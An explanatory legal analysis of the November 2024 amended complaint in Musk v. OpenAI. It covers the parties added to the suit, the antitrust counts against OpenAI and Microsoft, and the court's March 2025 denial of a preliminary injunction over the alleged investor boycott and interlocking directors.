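# The November 2024 amended complaint in Musk v. OpenAI and its antitrust claims

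## What the amended complaint changed and whom it added

*Musk v. OpenAI*, also called *Musk v. Altman*, is a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning a charity into a business for private gain. On 14 November 2024, Musk filed the First Amended Complaint. It added parties on both sides, including Microsoft, and the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken federal and California antitrust law.

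### How the dispute began

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Musk co-chaired its board and was its largest early donor. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, Musk and Zilis (2024) put his cash gifts at more than $44 million over about five years. OpenAI does not dispute the sum, but points out in its counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025) that he had pledged $1 billion.

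Musk and OpenAI give different accounts of 2017. Musk says Altman and Brockman pressed him to let the nonprofit become a for-profit company. He replied in September that they should either leave and start one or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Altman wrote back that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI says all the founders, including Musk, agreed that they needed a for-profit arm to pay for computing power. It says the talks failed because Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive, and that he later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. The amended complaint concedes that Musk "briefly toyed with the idea" of using Tesla to fund the nonprofit. He left the board on 21 February 2018.

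After Musk left, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, a partnership called OpenAI, L.P. It formed the partnership in September 2018 and announced it in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times, Musk believes), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Much of the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property moved to the for-profit arm, and by late 2024 Musk was suing twenty for-profit OpenAI affiliates. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and, according to the amended complaint, $13.75 billion in total.

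Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that suit in June, as Entrepreneur reports, and sued again in federal court on 5 August.

### Three events and eleven more claims

The August complaint had 15 claims in 83 pages. The November one had 26 in 107, by the count of Blumberg and Burnson (2024), in *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist*. Musk and Zilis give three events as the reason for refiling:

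- OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, which the August complaint had only predicted, was "now in full swing", with investment banks hired and a two-year deadline set.
- OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund rivals such as xAI (the investor condition).
- OpenAI's safety practices had gone from poor to harmful, with researchers resigning and whole safety teams dissolved.

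Only the investor condition is an antitrust matter on its face. The decline in safety supports other claims, mainly the contract and false-advertising claims. OpenAI rejects the word "conversion", saying that the nonprofit would survive and only the business beneath it would become a public benefit corporation.

The complaint is "verified", meaning that Musk and Zilis signed it under penalty of perjury. This provides less assurance than it seems to, because much of the complaint, including the allegation about the investor condition, rests on "information and belief", the legal phrase for what someone believes without first-hand knowledge.

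### What each new party was there to do

Adding xAI as a plaintiff gave the complaint a competitor that could claim injury. To have antitrust standing, a private plaintiff must show that the unlawful conduct hurt the plaintiff itself, through the thing that makes the conduct unlawful, and in a way that antitrust law exists to prevent. A shop that can't get stock because of a boycott can sue, for example, but an owner whose shares in the shop lose value generally cannot. Musk was in the owner's position. xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, could claim that it had lost investors, paid more for computing power and struggled to hire.

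In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had no standing of his own to challenge the investor condition, and continued the analysis with xAI alone. The injuries listed for xAI vary in strength. One is "lower prices for their generative AI products", which hurt a seller but are, other things being equal, what customers want from competition.

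**Shivon Zilis** had advised OpenAI since 2016 and later sat on its board. The Bangkok Post's *Elon Musk adds Microsoft to suit against OpenAI* describes her as an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and the mother of three of his children. She sued only on behalf of OpenAI, Inc. and asked for nothing for herself. This is called a derivative claim, which belongs to an organisation but is brought by someone entitled to act for it because those in charge will not.

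Zilis was useful to the case because she was a member of OpenAI, Inc. later than Musk. The plaintiffs claimed the right to sue on its behalf as former members, each for transactions that took place at least partly during his or her own membership. Musk's membership ended in February 2018, before OpenAI, L.P. existed. Zilis says she was a member from 11 March 2019 to 23 March 2023, which covers most of the dealings with Microsoft. OpenAI formed the partnership in the middle of the roughly one-year gap between their memberships. This is presumably why the complaint alleges that Altman and Brockman had settled on raising money from shareholders by 11 February 2018, ten days before Musk left.

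OpenAI's certificate of incorporation states that the corporation has no members, but its bylaws, on which the plaintiffs relied, provide for them. The judge did not need to resolve this conflict to dispose of one derivative claim, Count XXIII, which accused Altman and Brockman of self-dealing. The California statute behind that count lets a member sue, and she ruled in March 2025 that past membership is not enough.

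The plaintiffs accused **Microsoft** of conspiring with OpenAI in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, which forbids agreements between two or more parties in restraint of trade. They also accused it of unjust enrichment, interfering with Musk's contract, helping Altman and Brockman defraud him, aiding breaches of their duties to him, and racketeering. Some of these theories conflict. In places the complaint treats the two companies as one ("Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft"), but the conspiracy claims require them to be separate, and the claim about shared directors requires them to be competitors. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories in the alternative, but they cannot win on all of them.

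**Reid Hoffman and Deannah (Dee) Templeton** appear only in Counts XVI and XVII. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time. Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. Count XVI concerns these overlapping roles. Count XVII is broader and alleges that the defendants, including Hoffman and Templeton, solicited Musk's donations under false pretences, although the separate fraud counts name neither of them.

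The amended complaint also added **Rob Bonta**, California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. Under the self-dealing statute, the plaintiffs could bring Count XXIII only if he was a party. They had asked him to join them and he had not agreed, so they named him as a defendant but labelled him an "involuntary plaintiff". They alleged no wrongdoing by him.

California Attorney General Bonta filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to throw out claims because they fail in law even if every alleged fact is true. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), he argued that the complaint stated no claim against him and that the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many suits in federal court, barred the suit against him. In April 2025 his office formally declined to join Musk's side. The Star's *California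 attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office saw no showing that the suit would serve the public and thought Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. A group led by Musk had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI that February. Musk's side asked again and was refused a second time in June, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

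### The competition counts

Nine of the 26 counts concern competition. Musk and xAI bring all nine, and Zilis joins none of them. In the table, "OpenAI" means the nonprofit and its twenty affiliates.

| Count | Statute | Conduct attacked | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| IX | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements restraining trade: the investor condition, exclusive deals, below-cost pricing, shared directors and more | Microsoft, OpenAI |
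| X | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Monopolising generative AI, or attempting or conspiring to, by the same conduct | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| XI | Cartwright Act (California), § 16720 | The same conduct, as a "trust" that restricts trade | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| XII | Unfair Practices Act (California), § 17043 | Selling computing power and AI products below cost; secret discounts | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| XIII | Clayton Act, Section 3 | Sales on condition that the buyer avoid the seller's rivals | Microsoft, OpenAI |
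| XIV | Cartwright Act, § 16727 | The same conditions, under state law | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| XV | Clayton Act, Section 7 | Acquiring shares or assets where the effect may be to lessen competition | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| XVI | Clayton Act, Section 8 | Interlocking directorates: one person as director or officer of two competitors | All defendants except Bonta |
| XVII | Unfair Competition Law (California), § 17200 | Soliciting donations under false pretences, plus every other violation alleged | All defendants except Bonta |

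Several of the nine counts overlap. Counts IX, X and XI share a single list of conduct, which includes the investor condition, overpaying engineers to keep them from rivals, and breaking promises made to Musk. Count XIV repeats Count XIII under state law.

On Counts IX to XVI, the plaintiffs seek treble damages (three times their proven losses), legal fees and court orders to stop the conduct. Under Count XVII, they could recover restitution instead of damages. The complaint names no total. Reuters' *Musk expands lawsuit against OpenAI, adding Microsoft and antitrust claims* highlighted the demands to void OpenAI's licence to Microsoft and to make the companies give up "ill-gotten" gains. However, the demand to void contracts is part of the claims about Musk's donations, for which he also seeks a constructive trust, an order treating property as held for its rightful owner. OpenAI told Reuters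 that the new suit was "even more baseless and overreaching than the previous ones". Microsoft declined to comment.

### How a court tests such claims

Courts read the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade as a ban on unreasonable ones, which they identify in two main ways. Some conduct is a per se violation, so reliably harmful that the plaintiff need not prove any effect on the market. If the only two bakeries in a town agree on the price of bread, they have broken the law, and they cannot defend themselves by arguing that the price was fair. Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, which weighs the actual effect on competition against the justifications. Suppose a brewery lends a pub the money for a new kitchen, and the pub agrees to sell only that brewery's beer. The deal probably harms nobody if there are a dozen other pubs nearby, but it may well be illegal if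 the brewery has the same agreement with every pub in the county.

The difference between the per se rule and the rule of reason matters a great deal to a plaintiff, because the rule of reason requires detailed evidence about market power and market structure. Musk and Zilis therefore plead the investor condition and the shared directors as per se violations. As a fallback, they argue that the rest of the alleged conduct is so plainly harmful that a "quick look", a shortened rule of reason, is enough.

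The plaintiffs did not wait for trial to try this out. Soon after filing they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order restraining the defendants while the case went on. They wanted the court to bar four things: the investor condition, the board overlaps, the for-profit conversion, and OpenAI's dealings with companies in which the defendants had a financial stake. Anyone asking for such an order must show four things:

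1. The claim is likely to succeed.
2. Without the order the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, the kind that money cannot put right later.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the order.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

Federal courts in California apply these requirements on a sliding scale. Serious questions about the merits can be enough if the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff and the other two requirements are met.

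Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests on 4 March 2025. In the same order she offered a fast trial, in the autumn of 2025, on whether the conversion would breach a charitable trust, and perhaps on the related contract claims. If that trial went ahead, she would stay all the other claims, including the antitrust counts, suspending them without deciding them. She doubted that the whole case could be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028.

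## The two sides' cases on competition in generative AI

The injunction motion raised only two parts of the competition case, the investor condition and the shared directors. In their full case, Musk and xAI allege that Microsoft and OpenAI together already dominate generative AI, and that nearly everything about the two companies' partnership, from the price of computing power to the salaries of engineers, helps preserve that dominance.

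### The market and its barriers

To show that a company dominates a market, a plaintiff first has to define the market, meaning the products customers treat as substitutes and the area where sellers compete. A baker who sells every croissant in town has little power over the price if customers will readily switch to bagels.

Musk and Zilis propose a worldwide market for "generative AI models and platforms", excluding countries such as China that heavily restrict internet access. They leave out systems built for one task, because a generative model can write a story, write code and plan a holiday for a user with no training. Their examples are ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA, Mistral, Grok and Perplexity.

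They give two reasons why newcomers struggle. The first is the cost of chips, electricity and researchers, who are very scarce. The second is network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Developers build applications on a popular platform, which attracts more users, and the users' conversations help the company train a better model. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch. Inflection, a well-funded chatbot company that Hoffman had co-founded, reportedly gave up competing with OpenAI in March 2024, and most of its staff moved to Microsoft.

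In its strongest form, the plaintiffs' theory is that OpenAI's early lead is self-reinforcing and that the defendants also restrict the money, computing power, technology and staff that challengers need. The plaintiffs ask the court to consider the cumulative effect of these practices, so one that would be harmless alone might matter in combination with the others.

xAI had little evidence of network effects when it first had to produce some. In its March 2025 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that xAI's only support was a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead". That statement describes a head start, which is different from a network effect. Entry also became easier for some companies. Even *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, a later class-action complaint against the same partnership, concedes in a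 heading that the Chinese company DeepSeek "eroded" the computing barrier, though it did not eliminate it.

### What the 69% figure measured

The plaintiffs' central figure is the combined market share of OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk and Zilis allege, on information and belief, that the two companies held about 69% of the worldwide market at the end of 2023, and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was next with 8%. The sentence giving these figures introduces a chart, but it doesn't name a data provider or specify whether the shares are of revenue, users or something else.

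The 69% figure probably doesn't count people using chatbots, because AWS ranks second and none of the eight products that the plaintiffs list belongs to Amazon. It more likely counts what businesses paid for access to models, often through a cloud provider. If so, part of Microsoft's share may come from selling OpenAI's technology under licence, and the 69% would partly consist of OpenAI's models sold under two names.

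Musk and xAI need the court to combine OpenAI's and Microsoft's market shares. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, observed in *Image Technical Services v. Eastman Kodak* (1997) that courts generally require a share of about 65% as initial proof of market power. The combined share of 69% exceeds that threshold, but neither company could reach it alone unless the other had 4% or less. In *Rebel Oil v. Atlantic Richfield* (1995), the same court refused to add competitors' shares together for a claim of attempted monopolisation, because one firm alone must have the power to shut out competition. The plaintiffs could get around this by proving a conspiracy to monopolise, which they plead in the alternative, or by persuading the court to treat OpenAI and Microsoft as a single enterprise.

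Another problem is that the market-share figure describes the end of 2023, when xAI was nine months old and had barely entered the market. Count X describes the share as the "direct and intended result" of a list of conduct, but the list includes the investor condition, which dates from October 2024, too late to have affected the 2023 share. Elsewhere in the complaint, Musk attributes OpenAI's lead to his own recruiting and money. A lead built on good researchers and early funding is lawful under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which punishes companies that win or keep a monopoly by excluding rivals.

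Musk's lawyers relied on the figure again in March 2025, according to MLex's *Musk defends US claims against Microsoft, OpenAI* (2025). That May, the *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk and X.AI Corp., 2025) repeated the antitrust allegations without changing their substance. By mid-2026, the figure was two and a half years old.

xAI has since drawn the market differently elsewhere. In August 2025 it joined X Corp., Musk's social media company, in suing Apple and OpenAI in Texas. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports that they put OpenAI's share of generative AI chatbots at 80%. Judge Mark Pittman let that case proceed, but CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* notes that he expressly made no judgment on its merits. The two figures can both be right, since chatbots are a narrower market than models and platforms. However, if OpenAI alone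 has 80% of chatbots, Copilot can have at most 20%, and Microsoft looks less like half of a monopoly.

### Exclusive deals

The plaintiffs challenge Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and OpenAI's obligation to get its computing power only from Microsoft. They say these arrangements violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, Section 3 of the Clayton Act and the corresponding section of California's Cartwright Act. Exclusive deals are common and often harmless, but they become unlawful when they shut rivals out of enough of a market to harm competition.

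Musk and Zilis put Microsoft's share of the worldwide market for computing power at 24% at the end of 2023, behind AWS at 31% and ahead of Google at 11%. They add that security and practical concerns largely limit American companies to those three. Even so, 24% is a modest share, and the arrangement directly shut out AWS and Google, which could not sell to OpenAI. xAI was a buyer of computing power, and its real grievance is that OpenAI got better terms, rather than that xAI was shut out.

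The licence affects xAI more directly, because xAI could not license OpenAI's models for itself. The plaintiffs also allege a condition barring Microsoft from using the AI of OpenAI's competitors. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that Microsoft is investing billions in other AI companies, although a company can invest in a supplier without using its products.

Section 3 of the Clayton Act is also limited to goods and other commodities, and cloud computing looks much more like a service. The Sherman Act covers services too, so the plaintiffs could lose the Clayton count and still pursue the same theory under the Sherman Act.

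In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing power with a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025 but kept its exclusive licence at that point. These changes weaken the case for a court order about future computing deals, but they are not a defence to a claim for damages over the earlier period.

### Prices below cost

Musk and xAI allege that Microsoft sold computing power to OpenAI for less than it cost to supply, and that both companies then sold AI to the public at a loss. They bring this pricing claim under the Sherman Act and California's Unfair Practices Act.

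The plaintiffs argue that Microsoft charged OpenAI far less than Microsoft's own costs, and far less than it charged similar customers. According to Musk and Zilis, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on computing power in 2017, or about $660,000 a month. In the two and a half years after Microsoft's 2019 investment, OpenAI spent less than $230,000 on all Microsoft products and services combined, or under $8,000 a month, even though its use of computing power was reportedly doubling every five months.

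But OpenAI may have paid in something other than cash. If Microsoft supplied part of its $1 billion investment as computing credits, for example, then OpenAI paid with a share of its future profits, and the small cash bill is a poor measure of the price. The two and a half years also ended by mid-2022, before ChatGPT launched, so they don't cover what OpenAI paid once it had a mass-market product.

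For the second layer, the plaintiffs point to OpenAI's losses. They say the company was on track to lose $5 billion in 2024, with projected spending of $8.5 billion on staff and training alone. They also say observers expected it to lose $14 billion a year by 2026.

Low prices violate federal antitrust law only if they meet two conditions that the Supreme Court set in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). The prices must be below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs, and the seller must have a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later by charging more. Courts usually look at the cost of supplying additional units, whereas the plaintiffs' figures are for the whole company. If answering one subscriber's questions costs $8 a month in computing, a $20 subscription leaves $12, but the company can still lose billions by training its next model. Recovering the losses would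 also be difficult. High entry costs might keep new competitors away, but Google and Meta are already in the market and have enough money to outlast a period of low prices.

The California statute is easier for a plaintiff because it includes overheads in the seller's costs and requires no proof that the seller could recover its losses. But the plaintiff must prove that the seller acted to injure competitors or destroy competition. Many young companies sell at a loss simply to win customers, so Musk and xAI would need evidence of purpose, such as internal documents. The same count alleges secret discounts in the form of priority access to cheap computing for OpenAI and technical information about the GPT models for Microsoft.

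### Pay, shared information and the $20 price

Musk and xAI also allege that the defendants offered "vastly inflated" pay, beyond any legitimate need, to stop competitors from hiring the same people. They list this under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement, but a company can decide by itself to pay high salaries. Bidding for engineers is also a form of competition that benefits the engineers. The claim would be stronger with proof that OpenAI or Microsoft hired people it had no use for.

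The allegation about sensitive information fits Section 1 better. The plaintiffs say OpenAI and Microsoft exchanged customer lists, pricing data and research, partly in order to fix prices. As evidence, Musk and Zilis cite three subscriptions:

- OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus.
- Less than a year later, Microsoft launched Copilot Pro, with almost the same benefits, at $20.
- A month after that, Google launched Gemini Advanced at $19.99.

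They argue that companies with such different costs would not have arrived at the same price so quickly by chance.

Google's price undercuts the argument, because the plaintiffs don't accuse Google of conspiring with anyone. If Google could choose $19.99 by looking at what its competitors charged, Microsoft could have chosen $20 in the same way. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct, without facts suggesting an agreement, does not state a claim under Section 1. OpenAI and Microsoft could have shared information through their close partnership, but that opportunity alone doesn't show that they agreed on prices.

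The price-fixing allegation also seems to conflict with the claim of below-cost pricing, since companies usually fix prices to keep them high. Both could be true if OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to keep prices low until competitors gave up. The plaintiffs hint at this when they say Google "had to" charge $19.99.

### The "de facto merger"

Section 7 of the Clayton Act can apply to partial acquisitions, though it exempts shares bought solely as an investment. Musk and xAI say Microsoft in effect merged with OpenAI while avoiding regulators' merger review.

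As evidence that Microsoft controls OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that it forced OpenAI to rehire Altman after his removal in November 2023 and to purge its board. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything" and describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". They also cite more ordinary ties, such as shared working space in San Francisco and engineers moving between the companies. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the relationship when the plaintiffs amended their complaint.

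Nadella's words are useful to the plaintiffs because he is the chief executive of Microsoft, a defendant. But they are ambiguous, because he might have said much the same thing to reassure customers that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI.

Part of the plaintiffs' argument relies on factors that courts use in another branch of law to decide whether a buyer is liable for a seller's debts: continuity of ownership, a nonprofit that had almost stopped operating (its 2022 revenue was $44,485) and a lack of provision for its creditors. These factors have little bearing on competition. The Section 7 count also challenges transfers between the OpenAI nonprofit and its own affiliates, which were never its competitors.

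A merger between Microsoft and OpenAI would let the plaintiffs add the companies' market shares together, but it would weaken the conspiracy claims. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024 named OpenAI as a competitor for the first time. The plaintiffs suggest that pressure from regulators prompted the change, though the listing also helps their claim about shared directors.

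OpenAI's later restructuring makes the merger theory harder to sustain. Microsoft received a 27% stake in October 2025 while the nonprofit stayed in control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). A stake of that size can bring a great deal of influence, and Section 7 can apply to it, but it is far from what the plaintiffs predicted in 2024, when they wrote that OpenAI was fast becoming a Microsoft subsidiary.

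### What xAI says it lost

Musk and Zilis list five injuries to xAI:

- Investors declined to fund it because of the investor condition.
- It could not license OpenAI's technology, because Microsoft's licence was exclusive.
- It could not buy computing power from Microsoft on terms close to OpenAI's, and so had to spend heavily on its own infrastructure.
- It had difficulty recruiting scientists and other skilled staff.
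- OpenAI and Microsoft gained an unfair advantage by exchanging sensitive information that xAI could not see.

The investor injury is most clearly linked to a restraint on competition, if the condition existed. The second and third injuries are weaker, because antitrust law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with and rarely requires it to help a rival on favourable terms. xAI could also have sought computing power from AWS or Google.

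Musk's answer on the licence is unusual. He argues that OpenAI had promised to share its technology, and Counts IX to XI therefore allege that breaking its promises was itself anticompetitive. But a broken promise is normally a matter for contract or charity law. For an antitrust claim, xAI would have to show that breaking the promise harmed competition.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft answered

The two companies first replied in December 2024, when they opposed the injunction. Law360's *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move* (2024) reports that they described themselves as partners on limited tasks, denied that any agreement between them broke federal law, and said that funding for AI remained robust. If the partnership is as limited as they say, many of the practices in the complaint are decisions that one company made alone, such as what to pay an engineer or charge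 a subscriber, and Section 1 does not cover those. Robust funding matters because the plaintiffs claim that xAI and others cannot get the money they need to compete.

Gonzalez Rogers agreed with part of this when she ruled on the investor condition, writing that a close business relationship cannot by itself make one company responsible for the other's behaviour.

In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft moved to dismiss. OpenAI called the complaint "a grudge in search of a lawsuit" and said it failed to plead facts amounting to a claim, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft seek dismissal of Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Microsoft accused the plaintiffs of "peddling in conclusory statements and labels, and omitting allegations of essential elements". This objection is serious on a motion to dismiss, because a judge need not accept the labels a complaint attaches to its facts. For example,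 "Microsoft made Copilot Pro $20 a month" is a fact, while "Microsoft colluded to fix prices" is a conclusion that needs supporting facts.

Law360's *Parties To Musk's Suit Over ChatGPT Funding Seek Dismissal* (2025) reports that the defendants also argued that the plaintiffs had shown no competitive injury from the partnership. If Microsoft's money and computers made ChatGPT better or cheaper, for example, that would hurt xAI but benefit ChatGPT's users, so it would not give xAI antitrust standing. Musk's lawyers responded in March 2025 that the defendants' joint conduct was a "classic pattern of anticompetitive market strangulation", in the words of MLex's summary.

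OpenAI's public statements have focused on Musk's motives. In December 2024, it wrote that he "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom" (quoted in The Star, *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion*, 2024). In October 2025, responding to a separate xAI lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) included the antitrust claims among his "meritless theories". Its website attributes his lawsuits partly to a "desire to derail a competing AI company". None of these statements is a legal defence, because competitors bring many antitrust cases out of self-interest and some of those cases have merit.

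The defendants have had little opportunity to answer the broader theory with evidence. In April 2025, Miller (2025) reported in *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed* that Gonzalez Rogers would stay the antitrust claims. In July 2026, Swift and Wilts (2026) wrote in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that it was unclear whether the claims were strong enough to succeed, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at the trial of the other claims.

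Other plaintiffs accuse the same partnership of restricting OpenAI's output and putting a floor under ChatGPT's prices, which is nearly the opposite of Musk and xAI's claim that it made AI too cheap. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that the other plaintiffs' theory "makes no economic sense", according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025). The two accusations could both be true of different periods or products, but a court that accepted one would have good reason to examine the other closely.

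## The investor condition and the shared board members

Musk's lawyers chose the investor condition and the shared directors for the injunction motion because they thought "the public record alone" showed illegal conduct (Toberoff & Associates, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). This was a risky basis for such a drastic request, because the public record on the investor condition was mostly newspaper articles.

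### Two kinds of group boycott

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to cut a rival off from something it needs, such as money. A boycott can be a per se violation only if it involves a horizontal agreement, meaning one between firms at the same level of a market. An agreement between a company and its investor is vertical, and courts normally judge it under the rule of reason.

Suppose two funds, A and B, both want to invest in OpenAI. There are two ways a boycott of xAI could work:

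- **Classic boycott:** OpenAI and Microsoft, which both compete with xAI, agree to turn away any fund that backs xAI. The horizontal agreement is between OpenAI and Microsoft, and it doesn't matter whether A and B ever speak to each other.
- **Hub-and-spoke boycott:** OpenAI (the hub) presses A and B (the spokes) to stay away from xAI, without any help from Microsoft. If each fund accepts independently, there are only two vertical agreements. If A accepts on the understanding that B will too, the funds have made a horizontal agreement with each other.

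The plaintiffs argued both. For the classic version, they relied on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and on the roughly $750 million Microsoft put into the October 2024 funding round. For the hub-and-spoke version, they asked the court to infer an agreement among the investors. They argued that giving up xAI made sense for an investor only if the others did too, since otherwise some funds could invest in several AI companies while others could not. Investors in the same round also had the opportunity to collude.

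The argument about incentives is weak on the plaintiffs' own facts. They say demand for OpenAI's shares far exceeded supply. If so, a fund might have accepted the condition just to be allowed to invest, whatever the other funds did.

Law360 reported that Microsoft replied that its relationship with OpenAI was vertical. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission addressed this point in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They took no position on the facts, but said that a boycott with a vertical element can still be a per se violation if it also has a horizontal one. They added that a tacit agreement is enough, and that a court may infer one if a firm invites others to join a boycott and they then act as though they have accepted.

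### Newspaper reports and late declarations

The plaintiffs' main evidence was a Financial Times article of 3 October 2024, which they quote in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024). The newspaper reported that OpenAI, while raising $6.6 billion, had asked investors to avoid backing rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. Three people familiar with the talks said OpenAI had made clear it expected exclusivity. One person said OpenAI offered investors shares but wanted them closely involved in the business, "so you can't commit to our competitors". The plaintiffs also submitted articles from Reuters and the Wall Street Journal.

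The plaintiffs went further than the Financial Times, alleging that Altman made exclusivity a condition of investing and that he acted "in concert with and at the urging of other Defendants". The passages they quote from the article do not describe Microsoft taking part in the request.

OpenAI called the injunction motion an "evidence-free effort to harass a competitor" and pointed out that Musk had not named a single investor who had turned xAI down because of a boycott, according to Law360. xAI then filed several declarations with its reply brief. One declarant said it was "common knowledge" among investors that OpenAI imposed the condition. xAI's chief financial officer said an OpenAI investor had told him it would not invest in xAI because of the condition.

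Gonzalez Rogers disregarded these declarations because xAI had filed them too late for the defendants to respond. She reasoned that xAI could have produced the evidence earlier if the condition was common knowledge, and added that the declarations would not have changed the result. The finance chief's account is the most specific evidence xAI had, but it is hearsay, a report of what someone else said outside court.

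xAI admitted that it could not provide a declaration from any investor. This would be unsurprising if the condition did not exist, but it would also be unsurprising if it did, because a fund that hopes to buy more OpenAI shares has little to gain from testifying against the company.

### Altman's sworn denial

At a hearing on 4 February 2025, the judge repeatedly asked for evidence of a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reports that she also ordered OpenAI to file a sworn declaration from Altman that he had never asked investors not to fund rivals.

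In the declaration, Altman denied telling investors in the October 2024 round that they could invest only if they stayed away from competitors. To his knowledge, nobody else at OpenAI had done so either. He said OpenAI had told certain investors, who were to receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis, that it would have to end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He said this protected OpenAI's sensitive information, and he understood it to be standard in the industry.

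Suppose Fund A wants to invest in OpenAI and later in xAI. The plaintiffs say A cannot buy OpenAI shares unless it promises not to invest in xAI. Altman says A can own shares in both companies. If A takes an active role at xAI, such as a board seat, he says OpenAI will stop sending it confidential information but A will keep its OpenAI shares.

Altman's declaration is narrower than the denial that Law360 says the judge ordered. In the passage the judge quoted, he denies that investors had to give up rivals to invest in OpenAI, but he does not deny that OpenAI asked them to. The Financial Times could therefore be right that OpenAI made the request, even if Altman is right that it was never a condition. A request from a company whose shares are hard to get may have much the same effect as a condition, but that would be difficult to prove.

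OpenAI also offered a business justification. Experienced venture capital firms can give a young company useful advice, and their advice is better if they see confidential information. They could misuse that information if they were also closely involved with a competitor. This is a good reason to limit who receives the information, but not to stop a fund that receives none from investing in xAI, so the exact terms matter. The investment agreements would be much better evidence of those terms than the articles or the declaration, but the judge did not mention seeing any agreements.

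### Why xAI lost on the investor condition

Musk had no standing to bring this claim himself. To sue over xAI's losses, he would in effect have had to argue that he was xAI's "alter ego", meaning that the law should treat him and the company as one. The judge warned at the hearing that this argument was "quite dangerous" for him because it could expose him to liability in other cases, and his lawyer confirmed that he was not making it. She then granted the defendants' motion to dismiss Musk's part of the claim.

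xAI's part failed for lack of evidence. In the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that she could consider hearsay at this stage, but gave the newspaper articles "little weight". Even if she relied on them, they mentioned Microsoft only in passing, as an investor in OpenAI. She found no admissible evidence that the two companies had agreed to a boycott, and xAI had not rebutted OpenAI's business justification.

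As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that a boycott is also illegal if the firms behind it dominate the market, cut a rival off from something it needs to compete, and have no plausible efficiency justification. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs had "woefully failed" to provide evidence for all three conditions.

The judge also found that even if the condition existed, xAI had not shown irreparable harm. xAI had offered second-hand evidence of one investor's decision, and it did not deny that it had raised over $11 billion, including from some of OpenAI's own investors. Those investors' funding seems inconsistent with a strict ban on investing in xAI. But the judge did not say when they invested, and any investment made before October 2024 would not be evidence against a condition imposed that month.

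The $11 billion is a good argument against an emergency order but a weaker defence to the boycott claim itself. In *PLS.com v. National Association of Realtors* (2022), which both the plaintiffs and the agencies cited, the Ninth Circuit held that competitors can be liable for a boycott even if they don't completely cut off the victim's supply. If xAI had to give up 12% of its shares to raise a sum that would otherwise have required 10%, it would be injured, but it could recover the difference in damages.

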